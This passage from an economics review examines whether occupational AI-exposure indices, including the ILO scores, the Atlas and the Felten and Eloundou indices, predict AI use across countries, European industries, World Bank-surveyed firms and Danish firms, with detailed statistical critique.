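This happens because the index is already so close to a count of office workers. White-collar share alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure, and adding income raises that to 93%. Counting sales workers as white-collar raises it from 91% to 96% without income. Murugan and colleagues also scored occupations by how much they depend on computers, reading and administration rather than strength and stamina. The national average of that score explains 97% of the variation in exposure.

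The choice of AI exposure scores barely changes how countries rank. When Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO's scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues, the new ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.993 with the old one. The two sets of scores differ for some occupations, such as computing professionals and assemblers, but too few people work in them to change a national average much. So a good result in this test can't show that one set of occupation scores is better than another, because almost any index that rates office work high and farm work low would have passed.

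### Is the index redundant?

National exposure scores don't usefully improve predictions of which countries use AI most when income and the share of workers in white-collar jobs are already known. Those two measures are also easier to find.

Exposed work may still affect AI use. White-collar share is a crude exposure index that scores every office job 1 and every other job 0, so adding it to the model removes most of what the better-known index was supposed to measure. The result could mean that countries use more AI because more of their people do office work, which is what the theory behind exposure predicts. White-collar share improves on income for all three outcomes, as it should if this explanation is right.

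The data also don't rule out a separate effect of exposure. With income and white-collar share held constant, only about 7% of the variation in exposure remains, so the estimate of its effect is very imprecise. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% less use to two and a half times as much use for each 0.10 increase in exposure.

The simple count of office workers may do slightly better than the detailed scores because the scores give farm work a low value but not zero. In Burundi, subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of the country's total exposure because there are so many of them. Few of them are likely to use Claude, and the count of office workers leaves them out.

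Occupational structure is a plausible mechanism, but a correlation between countries is weak evidence for it because places with many office jobs also tend to have more computers and faster internet connections. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) lists infrastructure, regulation, awareness of Claude and trust in AI alongside economic structure as possible reasons for uneven use. Evidence from within the United States, where infrastructure and national regulation vary less, gives the mechanism some support. Anthropic found in January 2026 that states with more computer and mathematical professionals used Claude systematically more, whereas GDP per head explained most of the unevenness between countries.

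If office jobs lead people to use AI more, the extra use should be for work. Murugan and colleagues can't test this because their three measures combine work with other uses, such as homework and recipes.

### Work use and total use

Garg and colleagues did separate the two. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the share of each country's use that is work-related, as well as figures on total use. Garg and colleagues correlated both with the Atlas scores, then repeated the exercise after removing log GDP per capita, internet use and world region. These are the results for the share of tasks that the Atlas counts as exposed:

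| Measure of use | Countries | Correlation with exposure | After removing income, internet use and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ChatGPT use (rank) | 109 | 0.885 | 0.162 |
| Total Claude use per head | 95 | 0.633 | −0.156 |
| Work-related share of ChatGPT use | 105 | 0.201 | 0.403 |
| Work-related share of Claude use | 95 | 0.342 | 0.469 |

Before the adjustment, Atlas scores have a correlation of 0.885 with ChatGPT use. This strong correlation gives an R² of 0.78, close to the 0.81 that Murugan and colleagues found, even though the Atlas uses no employment data. After the adjustment, neither the ChatGPT correlation nor the Claude correlation differs clearly from zero. The usual formula gives confidence intervals of about −0.03 to 0.35 for ChatGPT and about −0.35 to 0.06 for Claude.

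The correlations with work-related use went up instead. Removing a shared cause normally weakens a correlation, but a third variable can also hide a relationship if it strongly affects one measure and has little to do with the other. Statisticians call this suppression.

Suppose that income accounts for 75% of the variation in exposure and has no connection with the work-related share. Then three quarters of the differences in exposure are irrelevant to the outcome and act like noise. The formula for a partial correlation reduces to

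0.201 / √(1 − 0.75) = 0.40

which is almost exactly the adjusted figure for ChatGPT. The real calculation removes three variables, and they need not be completely unrelated to the work-related share, but the principle is the same.

Richer countries have more office work, which might raise the share of their AI use that is for work, but two things could offset this. First, Anthropic (2026) describes an adoption curve in which early users focus on valuable tasks such as coding, and later users make a much wider range of requests. Personal use may therefore make up more of the total where AI is already common, as it is in many rich countries. Second, employees of large firms may use AI for work through company accounts, which are not included in OpenAI's country data.

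The contrast between work use and total use is a good sign for the Atlas. Its scores come entirely from work tasks, so they should track AI use at work more closely than AI use in general. If the language model had only given higher scores to richer or more digital countries, we would expect the scores to predict total use at least as well as the work-related share. The results for AI-material tasks are similar. After the adjustment, their correlations with the work-related share are 0.472 for ChatGPT and 0.503 for Claude, slightly higher than those for all exposed tasks. We would expect this difference because the outcome is AI use, and the score for all exposed tasks also covers machinery and ordinary software.

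The comparison has a weakness because total use is an amount and the work-related share is a proportion. Suppose people in one country send 100 messages each, 30 of them for work, and people in another send 50, 25 of them for work. The second country has the higher work-related share (50% against 30%) but less work use per person. A country could therefore have both high exposure and a high work-related share simply because its people make little personal use of AI. This is a real possibility for Claude, since the adjusted correlation between exposure and total use is slightly negative.

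Anthropic publishes both figures, so multiplying them would give work-related use per person. If work-related use still correlated with exposure after the adjustment, that would be much better evidence that exposed work leads people to use AI.

### The same activity in different countries

The main claim of the Atlas is that the same task is more exposed in some countries than in others, which national totals can't test. Garg and colleagues tested the claim with Claude data from 95 countries in April and May 2026. They divided each activity's share of a country's Claude use by its share of Claude use worldwide. If preparing invoices made up 0.4% of use in one country and 0.2% worldwide, the ratio would be 2. The outcome in their model is the logarithm of this ratio.

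They then included two sets of fixed effects to remove differences that could produce a misleading correlation. The country effects remove anything that influences all of a country's activities equally, such as general enthusiasm for Claude. The activity-by-month effects remove each activity's worldwide popularity in each month. The test then measures whether people in a country use Claude relatively more for the activities that the Atlas rates as unusually exposed there. A fixed score could not contribute to this test because it gives an activity the same value in every country.

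O*NET groups single tasks into progressively broader activities. Garg and colleagues ran the test at four levels:

| Level of activity | Number of activities | Coefficient for all exposure | Coefficient for AI-material exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 1,137 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Detailed activities | 432 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Intermediate activities | 156 | 0.099 | 0.112 |
| General activities | 34 | 0.193 | 0.205 |

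The coefficients are standardised, so for single tasks, an exposure score one standard deviation higher goes with relative use only 0.021 standard deviations higher. Squaring the coefficients gives the share of the remaining variation that exposure explains, about 0.04% for single tasks and 4% for general activities.

The task-level result is probably not pure chance. When Garg and colleagues shuffled the countries' labels and allowed for having tried several combinations of scores and outcomes, results this strong were uncommon (p = 0.035). But with more than 31,000 observations, even a tiny association can be statistically significant. The Atlas's task scores are almost no help in predicting which tasks Kenyans give to Claude more often than other people do.

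Averaging probably explains part of the increase at broader levels, because combining many tasks tends to cancel errors in individual ratings and in matching conversations to similar tasks. A less favourable explanation is that the ratings may capture only general differences between rich and poor economies. The fixed effects remove differences between rich and poor countries in their overall use of Claude, but not in the kinds of activity they use it for. If richer countries use Claude relatively more for office administration, and the language model gives office administration a larger bonus in richer countries, the test will show an association. Letting the effect of income differ for each activity would show whether the Atlas contains more specific information.

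Missing data are another concern. The task-level model used only 31,289 (about 14%) of the 216,030 possible observations (95 countries × 1,137 tasks × two months). Small countries are likely to have figures only for their most popular tasks. The estimates also became imprecise when Garg and colleagues gave more weight to activities that account for more use.

A secondary test used Anthropic's classification of conversations by whether Claude automates the work or assists the person doing it. For broader activities, automation was more common where the Atlas rated technology as mainly replacing workers (p = 0.044), but this result also became imprecise with weighting.

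### The adoption gap that did not appear

In the tests so far, the researchers looked for agreement between exposure and use. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also predicted where the two would differ. Before collecting the main ratings, they registered their prediction that people in middle-income countries would use AI less than their jobs would allow.

As a first step, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the share of work people could hand over to an AI agent rises with income. It averages 22.5% in low-income countries, 28.3% in lower-middle-income countries, 35.0% in upper-middle-income countries and 48.7% in high-income countries. Across 146 countries, the share is about five percentage points higher for each doubling of GDP per capita.

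This confirmed their first country hypothesis, but the test was an easy one. The index uses fixed scores, so the pattern only shows that richer countries have more of the jobs the models rated highly. The size of the gap also depends on the task list. When the researchers replaced O*NET with a European list of skills, the slope fell by about a third.

The prediction about use was riskier. For 101 countries, the researchers expressed the delegable share and Claude use per working-age person as standard deviations from the average, then subtracted use from the delegable share. A positive difference means a country uses Claude less than its jobs suggest, relative to other countries. The researchers expected this difference to be larger in middle-income countries than in high-income ones.

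It was larger by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The two measures had a correlation of 0.86. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño concluded that AI use has so far followed the work that people could delegate.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The estimated gap for upper-middle-income countries was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.41, so a moderate gap is still possible. The test also didn't account for income, which alone correlates at about 0.91 with the logarithm of Claude use in Murugan and colleagues' data. Because the method compares each country with the average, it can't show whether people everywhere delegate much less than they could.

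Only low-income countries showed a clear difference, and it went the other way, at −0.81 standard deviations. This is more likely because use can't fall below zero than because people there use Claude more than their jobs would suggest. If most countries use Claude very little and a few use it heavily, a country with no use might be only one standard deviation below average in use while its delegable share is two below. Repeating the test with the logarithm of use would show how much of the result comes from this limit.

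Claude models produced the ratings in this study and the figures on use came from Claude records, so a shared bias could have raised the correlation of 0.86. This is probably not the main cause, because the index of Murugan and colleagues, which starts from the judgements of Polish workers and experts, has a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of Claude use.

### Blocked countries, rival products and ranks

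The usage data also limit what these tests can show, because some countries are missing where the product is not on sale. OpenAI lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries where it does not operate. Russia is in the top quarter of countries on the index of Murugan and colleagues, and China has the highest exposure in the Atlas. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether exposed work leads people to use a tool they can get, but the correlation then describes only the countries where OpenAI does business. Murugan and colleagues also have no exposure scores for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia, because those countries lack the detailed employment data they needed.

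People in many countries also use local products, such as GigaChat in Russia and CLOVA X in Korea, and this use does not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. Microsoft's measure does count visits to these and other local services. But it relies on data from Windows computers, which Misra and colleagues describe as limited for Russia, Iran and partly for China, the countries where local services matter most.

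OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. If firms in highly exposed countries buy more company accounts, the data will omit some of the use that an exposure index should predict.

OpenAI also publishes each country's rank instead of its number of messages per person. Ranks are evenly spaced even though use is very uneven. Anthropic reports that when Claude use per person is added up across countries, the top 20 countries account for 48% of the total. OpenAI (2026) points out that changes in rank reflect relative movement and not total use. Tanzania rose from 102nd to 96th in the first quarter of 2026, but it could have done so even if Tanzanians sent fewer messages than before, as long as use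 fell further elsewhere.

Microsoft publishes rates of AI use, but each rate depends partly on assumptions about access to computers. Misra and colleagues first estimate the percentage of Windows users who visit AI services. They multiply this by a device factor based on how many people have a computer or tablet. The factor runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices to 1 in countries around the 90th percentile. Then they add an estimate for phones. For example, if 30% of Windows users visit AI services in each of two countries with device factors of 1 and 0.2, the estimates before adding phones are 30% and 6%.

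The adjustment is sensible, because someone without a device can't use a chatbot. But countries with many office jobs also have many computers, so an exposure index would correlate with the adoption rate even if Windows users everywhere were equally likely to use AI. Misra and colleagues also blend the local figure with the global average in countries where few people agree to share their data, including parts of Europe. A country with half the average consent rate gets an even mix of the two. Many of these countries are rich and highly exposed, so the blending probably hides real differences in use and makes exposure look like a worse predictor than it is.

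Very small countries and those with too little data share a regional figure. Burundi, which has the lowest exposure score on Murugan and colleagues' index, shared one with Ethiopia, Uganda and five other countries in 2025. Murugan and colleagues dropped figures they could not match to a single country, so their test has the least information about the poorest places.

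## Do exposure scores predict firms' AI use across countries and industries?

National totals give researchers only one figure per country, and that figure follows income closely. Comparing industries within a country avoids this problem. Banks and hotels in Greece share the same national income, so income alone can't explain why one uses more AI than the other. Garg and colleagues tested the Atlas against industry data and found that its country-specific scores improve predictions of firms' technology use. But nearly all of the improvement comes from differences between whole countries, which income could still explain.

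### Predicting a country the model has not seen

A statistical model can fit the data used to build it just by reproducing the quirks of particular countries. Held-out prediction guards against this. Researchers fit the model to all countries but one, then use it to predict AI use in the country they left out. They repeat this for every country, so they never use a country's own adoption figures to predict its AI use.

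Researchers usually summarize the errors with the root-mean-square error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. Errors of 6, 6 and 6 percentage points have an RMSE of 6. Errors of 1, 1 and 16 also average 6, but their RMSE is 9.3.

Researchers test an exposure score by running the whole procedure with and without it and comparing the prediction errors for excluded countries. Adding a predictor can never worsen a model's fit to the data used to build the model, but it can easily worsen predictions for an excluded country. A lower error for excluded countries is therefore good evidence that the score contains information about adoption.

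It doesn't show what kind of information, though. A score that is only a substitute for national income could improve the prediction too.

### AI use in European industries

Garg and colleagues applied this method to Eurostat's figures for the share of firms with at least ten employees that use any AI technology. The data cover nine sectors in 23 countries, with one of the 207 combinations missing. The baseline model multiplies a fixed exposure score for each industry by the country's score on the AIPI. The alternative adds the Atlas's AI-material score for that industry in that country.

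Adding the Atlas score cut the RMSE from 11.691 to 10.798 percentage points (7.6%) and reduced the error in 19 of the 23 countries. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in RMSE is 0.55 to 1.24 points. Garg and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole countries instead of single industries, which is right because industries in the same country are not independent.

The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the predictions are still poor. The typical error is almost 11 points, which is large because only about a fifth of EU firms used AI even in 2025.

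Garg and colleagues then checked whether the Atlas ranks the sectors within each country correctly. They used a permutation test, in which they reassigned the countries' scores at random, so that Greece might receive Denmark's, and measured the match again. About 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the correct assignment (p = 0.303), so a country's own scores are not clearly better than another country's for ranking its sectors. This may be partly because the order of sectors is similar across countries, in which case even accurate country-specific scores would add little.

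A stricter check removes the average for each country and each sector. The remaining differences show, for example, whether Greek finance uses more AI than expected from the general levels in Greece and in finance. The correlation between these differences in AI use and the corresponding differences in Atlas scores was −0.299. Garg and colleagues conclude that the Eurostat test supports only the broad country and sector patterns. That is fair, but the result is worse than a lack of evidence, because AI use tends to be lower than expected where Atlas scores are higher than expected.

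One possible explanation is that as countries get richer, the gap between sectors shrinks in exposure but grows in actual AI use. In the Atlas, the exposed share in computer programming rises from 75% in upper-middle-income countries to 81% in high-income ones, while in building construction it rises from 24% to 43%, so the gap shrinks from 51 percentage points to 38. The gap in actual use may grow because software firms can use AI far more than builders only once adoption has taken off. The leftover differences would then have opposite signs even if both measures were accurate. Comparing ratios between sectors instead of percentage-point gaps would help to test this.

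Garg and colleagues also held out sectors instead of countries, so the model had to predict AI use in construction, for example, from the other eight sectors. The Atlas score then reduced the RMSE by only 0.039 points, compared with 0.892 when they held out countries. The score seems to help predict AI use in a new country when its industries are already in the data, but it helps very little with a new industry.

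As with the AIPI, Gemini's training data may have included the published Eurostat figures, so the exposure scores may already reflect adoption in countries that were not used to fit the statistical model. A cleaner test would use only adoption figures published after Gemini's training ended.

### When pooled data point the wrong way

A score can predict well across countries even if it is wrong about every industry within them. Suppose that two countries have three industries each, with these percentages for exposure and AI adoption:

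| Industry | Exposure, country A | Adoption, country A | Exposure, country B | Adoption, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 50 | 32 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 8 | 70 | 28 |

Within each country, the more exposed industries use less AI (correlation −1). But across all six industries pooled together, the correlation is +0.66, because country B has higher exposure and higher adoption than country A, and this difference outweighs the pattern within the countries. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

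Held-out prediction would not reveal the problem. The best straight line through the six points is

predicted adoption = 0.52 × exposure − 6

Suppose the three industries in a third country have exposure scores of 70, 80 and 90 and adoption rates of 52%, 50% and 48%. The line predicts adoption of 30.4%, 35.6% and 40.8%, with an RMSE of 15.6. Without the exposure scores, the best guess would be the average adoption in the first two countries, 20%, with an RMSE of 30.0. Using exposure nearly halves the error, even though the line ranks the third country's industries in reverse order of adoption.

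To find out whether more exposed industries use more AI, researchers have to compare industries within the same country. The Eurostat check that produced −0.299 also removes sector averages, so it tests only the Atlas's claims about how a sector's exposure differs from country to country. It doesn't show that exposed sectors use less AI in general.

Data on individual workers suggest that, within countries, exposure and AI use are usually positively related. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) estimates this relationship separately for 35 European countries, using a fixed exposure score for each occupation. In all 35, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI, and the result was statistically significant in 32. But the slope was roughly nine times as steep in Norway as in Romania or Portugal. The same exposure apparently leads to much more AI use in some countries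 than in others, which is a good reason for country-specific scores, even if the Atlas's scores don't yet predict differences between industries.

### From Burkina Faso to South Korea

European countries have a fairly narrow range of incomes, so Garg and colleagues ran a similar test on data from the World Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey for Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Croatia, Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Poland, Senegal, South Korea and Vietnam.

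The survey measures how advanced a firm's technology is, and AI is only a small part of that. *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2025) describes how more than 50 experts helped list 305 technologies for 63 business functions and rank them from simplest to most advanced. For marketing, the list starts with face-to-face conversations and moves through online chats, structured surveys and customer-management software to big-data analytics or AI. For preparing farmland, it runs from hoes and animal-drawn ploughs to tractors and GPS-guided equipment, so a farm that replaces its oxen with a tractor counts as more sophisticated without using any AI.

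Firms also do not always rely on the technology they own. In 63% of cases where a firm had several technologies for the same function, the one it used most was not the most advanced. A shop might have customer-management software and still do most of its marketing through WhatsApp.

For this test, Garg and colleagues used three Atlas scores for each industry, which separate exposed work by whether technology would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or plausibly do either. The baseline model gives each industry the same three scores in every country, while the alternative uses scores specific to each country. Both models also account for business function. The test covered 2,808 combinations of country, industry and function.

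Using the country-specific scores reduced the RMSE from 13.094 to 11.445 (12.6%) and raised the share of variation explained in the excluded countries from 35% to 50%. The error fell in 11 of the 12 countries. If it had been equally likely to rise or fall in each country, the chance that it would have fallen in at least 11 is about 0.3%. The size of the reduction in RMSE is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 3.71.

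As in Europe, the gain disappears at a finer level of detail. After Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the Atlas scores explained 0.08% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.0008, p = 0.807). They accept that the test supports the general level of the scores in each country but offers little evidence about particular industries.

The survey limits what the test can show. Fieldwork ran from June 2019 to the end of 2023, according to the notes to the public dataset (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2026), so the answers describe workplaces mostly before generative AI became common, while the Atlas describes conditions around 2026. The survey also covers only formal businesses with at least five workers, whereas the Atlas rates typical workplaces, many of which are informal in countries such as Burkina Faso. Among the countries in the test, response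 rates ranged from 15% in Croatia to 80% in Vietnam.

### Would national income do just as well?

The baseline in the World Bank test is easy to beat. Its fixed scores don't vary by country, so the model predicts the same technology for the accounts department of a food company in Ethiopia as for one in South Korea. Firms in richer countries tend to use more sophisticated technology, so almost any measure that distinguishes rich countries from poor ones would improve the predictions.

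A permutation test of the overall gain gave p = 0.001, but this doesn't rule out income as the explanation, because shuffling the countries' scores also breaks the link between the scores and national income. If Ethiopia receives South Korea's scores, the predictions will get worse whether Ethiopia's own scores reflected detailed information about its workplaces or only the fact that it is poor.

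The obvious remedy is to add log GDP per capita to the baseline, but Garg and colleagues don't report doing this for either the World Bank or the Eurostat test. If income and fixed scores together brought the World Bank error down to about 11.4, the Atlas would have done no better than GDP per capita, which is easy to look up. If the Atlas scores still reduced the error with income already in the model, they would contain information that income doesn't. With only 12 countries, the result would be imprecise but more informative than the present comparison.

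The Eurostat baseline is harder to improve on because it includes the AIPI, which is closely correlated with income and so indirectly accounts for much of income's effect. The 7.6% gain in Europe is therefore more impressive in one respect than the 12.6% gain in the World Bank data, although income could still predict adoption in ways the AIPI misses.

Garg and colleagues had the language model rate each task for 124 named countries and for a typical country in each of the World Bank's four income groups. They could rerun both prediction tests with the income-group scores. If these predicted as well as the country scores, naming the country would have added nothing useful to these predictions.

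### Robots in manufacturing

The Atlas also covers physical machinery, so Garg and colleagues compared this part with industrial robot use. They calculated the share of each country's manufacturing work that the Atlas rates as exposed through machinery. Across 23 European countries, this share has a correlation of 0.690 with the percentage of manufacturers that used industrial robots in 2022. Across 19 countries, it has a correlation of 0.476 with the logarithm of robot density (robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers), based on International Federation of Robotics figures for 2024.

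Both samples are small. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.39 to 0.86 for robot use and 0.03 to 0.77 for robot density, so the density result is barely distinguishable from zero.

Neither correlation controls for income. Robots are expensive and save more money where wages are high, and exposure through machinery in the Atlas is also higher in richer countries. If robot density and the Atlas measure each had a correlation of 0.69 with income, and nothing else connected them, their correlation with each other would be 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.476. To produce the correlation for robot use in the same way, the correlations with income would have to be about 0.83. The AI-material share and the AIPI are both more strongly correlated with income than that, though across a much wider range of countries.

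The size of a country's car industry could matter too, because car makers use so many robots. A better test would adjust for income and industrial structure, then check whether exposure through machinery predicts robot use better than exposure through software does. The robot data are consistent with the Atlas's machinery scores, but those scores may reflect only which countries are rich and industrial.

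### What else explains AI use in Europe

Even a perfect exposure score would leave much of firms' AI use unexplained, because adoption also depends on skills, management and regulation. In the Productivity Institute working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) studied these influences in 24 industries and 15 EU countries. They used 2021 to 2025 data from the same Eurostat survey as Garg and colleagues.

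One of their main measures is "extensive" adoption, the share of firms that use at least three kinds of AI. On average, it rose from about 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025. That year it was above 20% in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland but below 10% in Greece, Italy and France. It was also above 20% in telecommunications, publishing and IT services, but about 5% or less in construction and in hotels and restaurants.

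Their model removes the average for each country, industry and year. This also removes any fixed exposure score. The question that remains is why an industry uses more AI in one country than we would expect from the country and the industry alone, which is where the Atlas scores did badly. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower extensive adoption is when each characteristic is one standard deviation higher:

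| Characteristic of the industry in that country | Difference in extensive adoption |
|---|---|
| IT training and expertise | +0.195 |
| Organisational capital (mostly investment in management skills) | +0.180 |
| Share of workers aged 25 to 49 | +0.095 |
| Internet access, fast broadband and company websites | +0.047 (not statistically significant) |
| Obstacles to AI that firms report | −0.135 |

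Cette and colleagues measured all of these except the obstacles before the period they studied, so that growing AI use could not have caused them. Industries with good managers and IT staff may still differ from others in other ways, so they don't claim to have established causation.

Internet access matters little here, although it was the part of the AIPI that matched the Atlas best. The two results are compatible because internet access differs far more between Burkina Faso and Denmark than among European firms with at least ten employees. Skills and management may matter more once nearly everyone is online.

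National laws can also affect some industries more than others. Strict job protection, for instance, should burden industries with high staff turnover more. To test this, Cette and colleagues multiplied each country's index of job protection by each industry's usual staff turnover in the United States. They used American turnover because European laws could not have influenced it. Extensive adoption was lower where strict protection coincided with high turnover. It was also somewhat lower in industries that depend heavily on suppliers shielded from competition, such as energy and telecommunications companies, though this result was weaker.

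These findings show that the adoption data differ systematically between the same industries in different countries. Noise in the Eurostat survey therefore can't fully explain the Atlas's poor results at this level.

The obstacles most strongly linked to lower adoption seem to have changed. On average over 2021 to 2024, extensive adoption was lower where more firms cited costs or legal, ethical and privacy concerns. In 2025, lower adoption was most strongly linked to a lack of expertise, suitable data or compatible equipment, or a belief that AI would not be useful. A model fitted to the earlier years could therefore fail to capture the main obstacles in 2025.

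Reported obstacles are also a real example of how pooling can mislead. When Cette and colleagues removed the averages for each year, country and industry, more obstacles went with less adoption. The yearly averages alone would suggest the opposite, because most obstacles became more common as AI use grew. This may be because firms discover what they lack only when they try to use the technology.

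Cette and colleagues use AI exposure only to examine how the effect of workers' age on AI use varies. Industries with many workers under 25 generally use less AI, but this link nearly disappears in the most exposed industries. They suggest that AI helps inexperienced workers catch up. The difference may also arise because young people in low-exposure industries often do different work, such as serving customers, though leaving out retail, hotels and restaurants barely changed the result.

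IT skills and management are obvious additions to the baseline when testing an exposure index. The Atlas tends to rate work as more exposed where firms have digital systems, so its gain in the Eurostat test may partly reflect these skills. That would make the scores less useful to researchers who already have the underlying data, though it would not be a fault in the scores. Industry averages also can't show whether the firms with the most exposed workers are the ones that adopt AI. Testing this requires records of individual firms, like those available in Denmark.

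## Within one country, do firms with exposed workforces adopt more AI?

Firms in the same country share its income level, its laws and most of its infrastructure. To test an exposure index on such firms, researchers need to know which ones use AI and what jobs their staff did beforehand. Denmark has both, because its statistical office surveys firms about AI and can link the answers to employee registers. In the main Danish test, only one of five indices clearly predicted which firms had adopted AI, and it improved the predictions only slightly.

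### The Danish surveys

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses two surveys of private firms with at least five employees. The summer 2023 survey received 2,326 completed replies, a response rate of 23.1%, and the autumn 2024 survey received 1,907, or 18.9%. The researchers used the registers to give more weight to the kinds of firm that seldom replied. This corrects for differences in size, wages or staff, but not for the possibility that firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

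The study separates "core AI" (machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition) from generative AI, which the survey added in 2024. About 31% of firms used at least one type of core AI, 46% used none, and 23% didn't know. The researchers counted the "don't know" firms as non-adopters. If this misses a quarter of adopters at every level of exposure, a true adoption gap of 12 percentage points between more and less exposed firms will appear as 9.

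Older surveys included too few firms that used AI to support such a test. Pulito and colleagues cite a 2018 US business survey in which fewer than 6% of firms reported any AI-related technology. At that rate, their own sample of 2,799 firms would have included fewer than 170 adopters.

Researchers have often used job adverts to measure AI adoption. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, for example, found in 2022 that firms with AI-exposed workforces had cut their adverts for non-AI jobs. But Lodefalk, Kyvik Nordas and colleagues point out in *Who adopts AI?* (2025) that adverts are a poor measure of adoption, because they show the skills a firm wants in future, not the technology it uses now. A firm can give all its staff a chatbot without advertising for an AI specialist.

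### From occupations to firms

Researchers score a firm much as they score a country, by averaging the exposure of its occupations. They can weight each occupation by its share of the firm's workers or pay. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, a Canadian study from October 2026, weights by pay. Suppose a firm has two analysts who earn 100,000 each and have an exposure score of 0.8, and eight warehouse workers who earn 40,000 each and have a score of 0.1. The firm's exposure is 0.24 when weighted by workers and 0.37 when weighted by pay.

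Pulito and colleagues used each firm's occupational mix in 2015, before AI had spread, so that adopting AI could not have changed it. The 2015 data exclude firms founded since then, including AI startups, and add noise because some firms will have changed their staff considerably by 2023. Their separate analysis of what kinds of firm adopt AI uses workforce data from 2022.

They then fitted this model separately for each index:

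adoption = α + β × exposure + controls + industry + province + error

Adoption is 1 if the firm used core AI in 2023 or 2024 and 0 if it didn't. The exposure scores are standardised, so β is the difference in the probability of adoption between two otherwise similar firms whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. The industry and province terms restrict the comparison to firms in the same industry and Danish province. The controls are employment, revenue, age, foreign ownership, importing, exporting, the share of blue-collar workers, and Webb's patent-based measures of exposure to software and robots.

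### Which indices predicted adoption?

Three of the five indices have appeared in earlier sections: Webb's patent-based AI score, the AIOE of Felten and colleagues, and the scores of Eloundou and colleagues (here, the version rated by people). The fourth is an older index that Felten and colleagues published in 2018. The fifth, from *AI Unboxed and Jobs* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2024), tracks AI's yearly progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do.

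The table shows β in percentage points. The last two columns show the same test for robots and for a wider group of technologies that includes robots, automated storage and self-service kiosks.

| Index | Core AI | 95% confidence interval | Robots | Other advanced technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 0.7 | −3.2 to 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018 | −2.8 | −6.3 to 0.7 | −5.0 | −0.5 |
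| Felten and colleagues, 2021 (AIOE) | 6.9 | −0.5 to 14.3 | −3.3 | 2.3 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 3.8 | −1.3 to 8.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Engberg and colleagues | 8.9 | 2.6 to 15.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Pulito and colleagues conclude that benchmark-based indices predict adoption better than indices based on patents or focused on language models. The result for Engberg and colleagues' index has a p-value of about 0.005, so it would remain significant after correcting for the five indices tested. The AIOE's result is significant only at the 10% level and would no longer be significant after that correction.

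The evidence for the ranking as a whole is much weaker. The 2018 index of Felten and colleagues is also based on benchmarks, but it did worst of all. The confidence intervals overlap heavily. The top index is 5.1 points ahead of the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but the standard error of that difference would be 4.1 points if the errors in the two estimates were independent. They are probably correlated, since both estimates come from the same firms, so the true standard error may be smaller. The paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference.

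For the winning index, the researchers used the change in each occupation's exposure between 2015 and 2022, while the other indices give each occupation a single score. The winning index's advantage could therefore come from the benchmarks or from measuring recent change. Three of the four researchers who ran the test had also helped create that index, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the test.

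Even the best index only slightly improves a prediction of AI adoption that already accounts for a firm's size, industry and other characteristics. The model explains 21.4% of the variation in adoption with the index of Engberg and colleagues, compared with 20.8% with Webb's score, which adds almost nothing.

The result also describes large firms better than small ones, because the researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees in 2015. Before the correction for non-response, a firm with 1,000 employees counts as much as 100 firms with ten employees each. The paper's evidence on whether larger firms adopt more AI is inconsistent. One chart shows core AI adoption of about 40% among the smallest firms and 20% among those with more than 100 employees, but the regressions show larger firms adopting more. The chart of adoption by region contains the same five pairs of percentages as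 the chart by firm size, so one of the two is probably wrong.

### Does the ranking hold for generative AI?

The test doesn't cover generative AI, the technology Eloundou and colleagues set out to measure. It compares their scores with firms' use of machine vision and voice recognition as well as language processing. A language-model index could predict this combined use poorly and still be the best predictor of which firms use ChatGPT.

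Pulito and colleagues suggest that some indices fail because they capture advances that firms can't readily use. This is plausible for some patents but not for language models, since about half of Danish firms reported using generative AI in 2024, compared with 31% that used core AI.

The two outcomes overlap. Among firms that used generative AI or language processing in 2024, 41% used both. Among those that used generative AI or machine learning, 36% used both. An index that predicts core AI use should therefore also predict generative AI use to some extent, but the order of the indices could change.

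Staff education is another reason why an index that rates lawyers and marketing staff highly might match generative AI use more closely than core AI use. Among firms of similar size and digital maturity in the same industry, those with a non-STEM graduate share 10 percentage points higher are 3.1 points more likely to use generative AI. The same difference in STEM graduates goes with a 1.6-point higher chance, which is not statistically significant. For core AI, the figures are similar, at 1.8 points for non-STEM graduates and 1.6 for STEM graduates.

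The 2024 survey could provide the missing test, but only about half the firms were asked about generative AI. Halving the sample would make the standard errors about 40% larger, and they are already too large to separate most of the indices. It would help to pool several years of data and to ask how many employees use AI and how often, since a yes-or-no question becomes less informative as adoption spreads. By September 2026, 59% of Danish firms used AI, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

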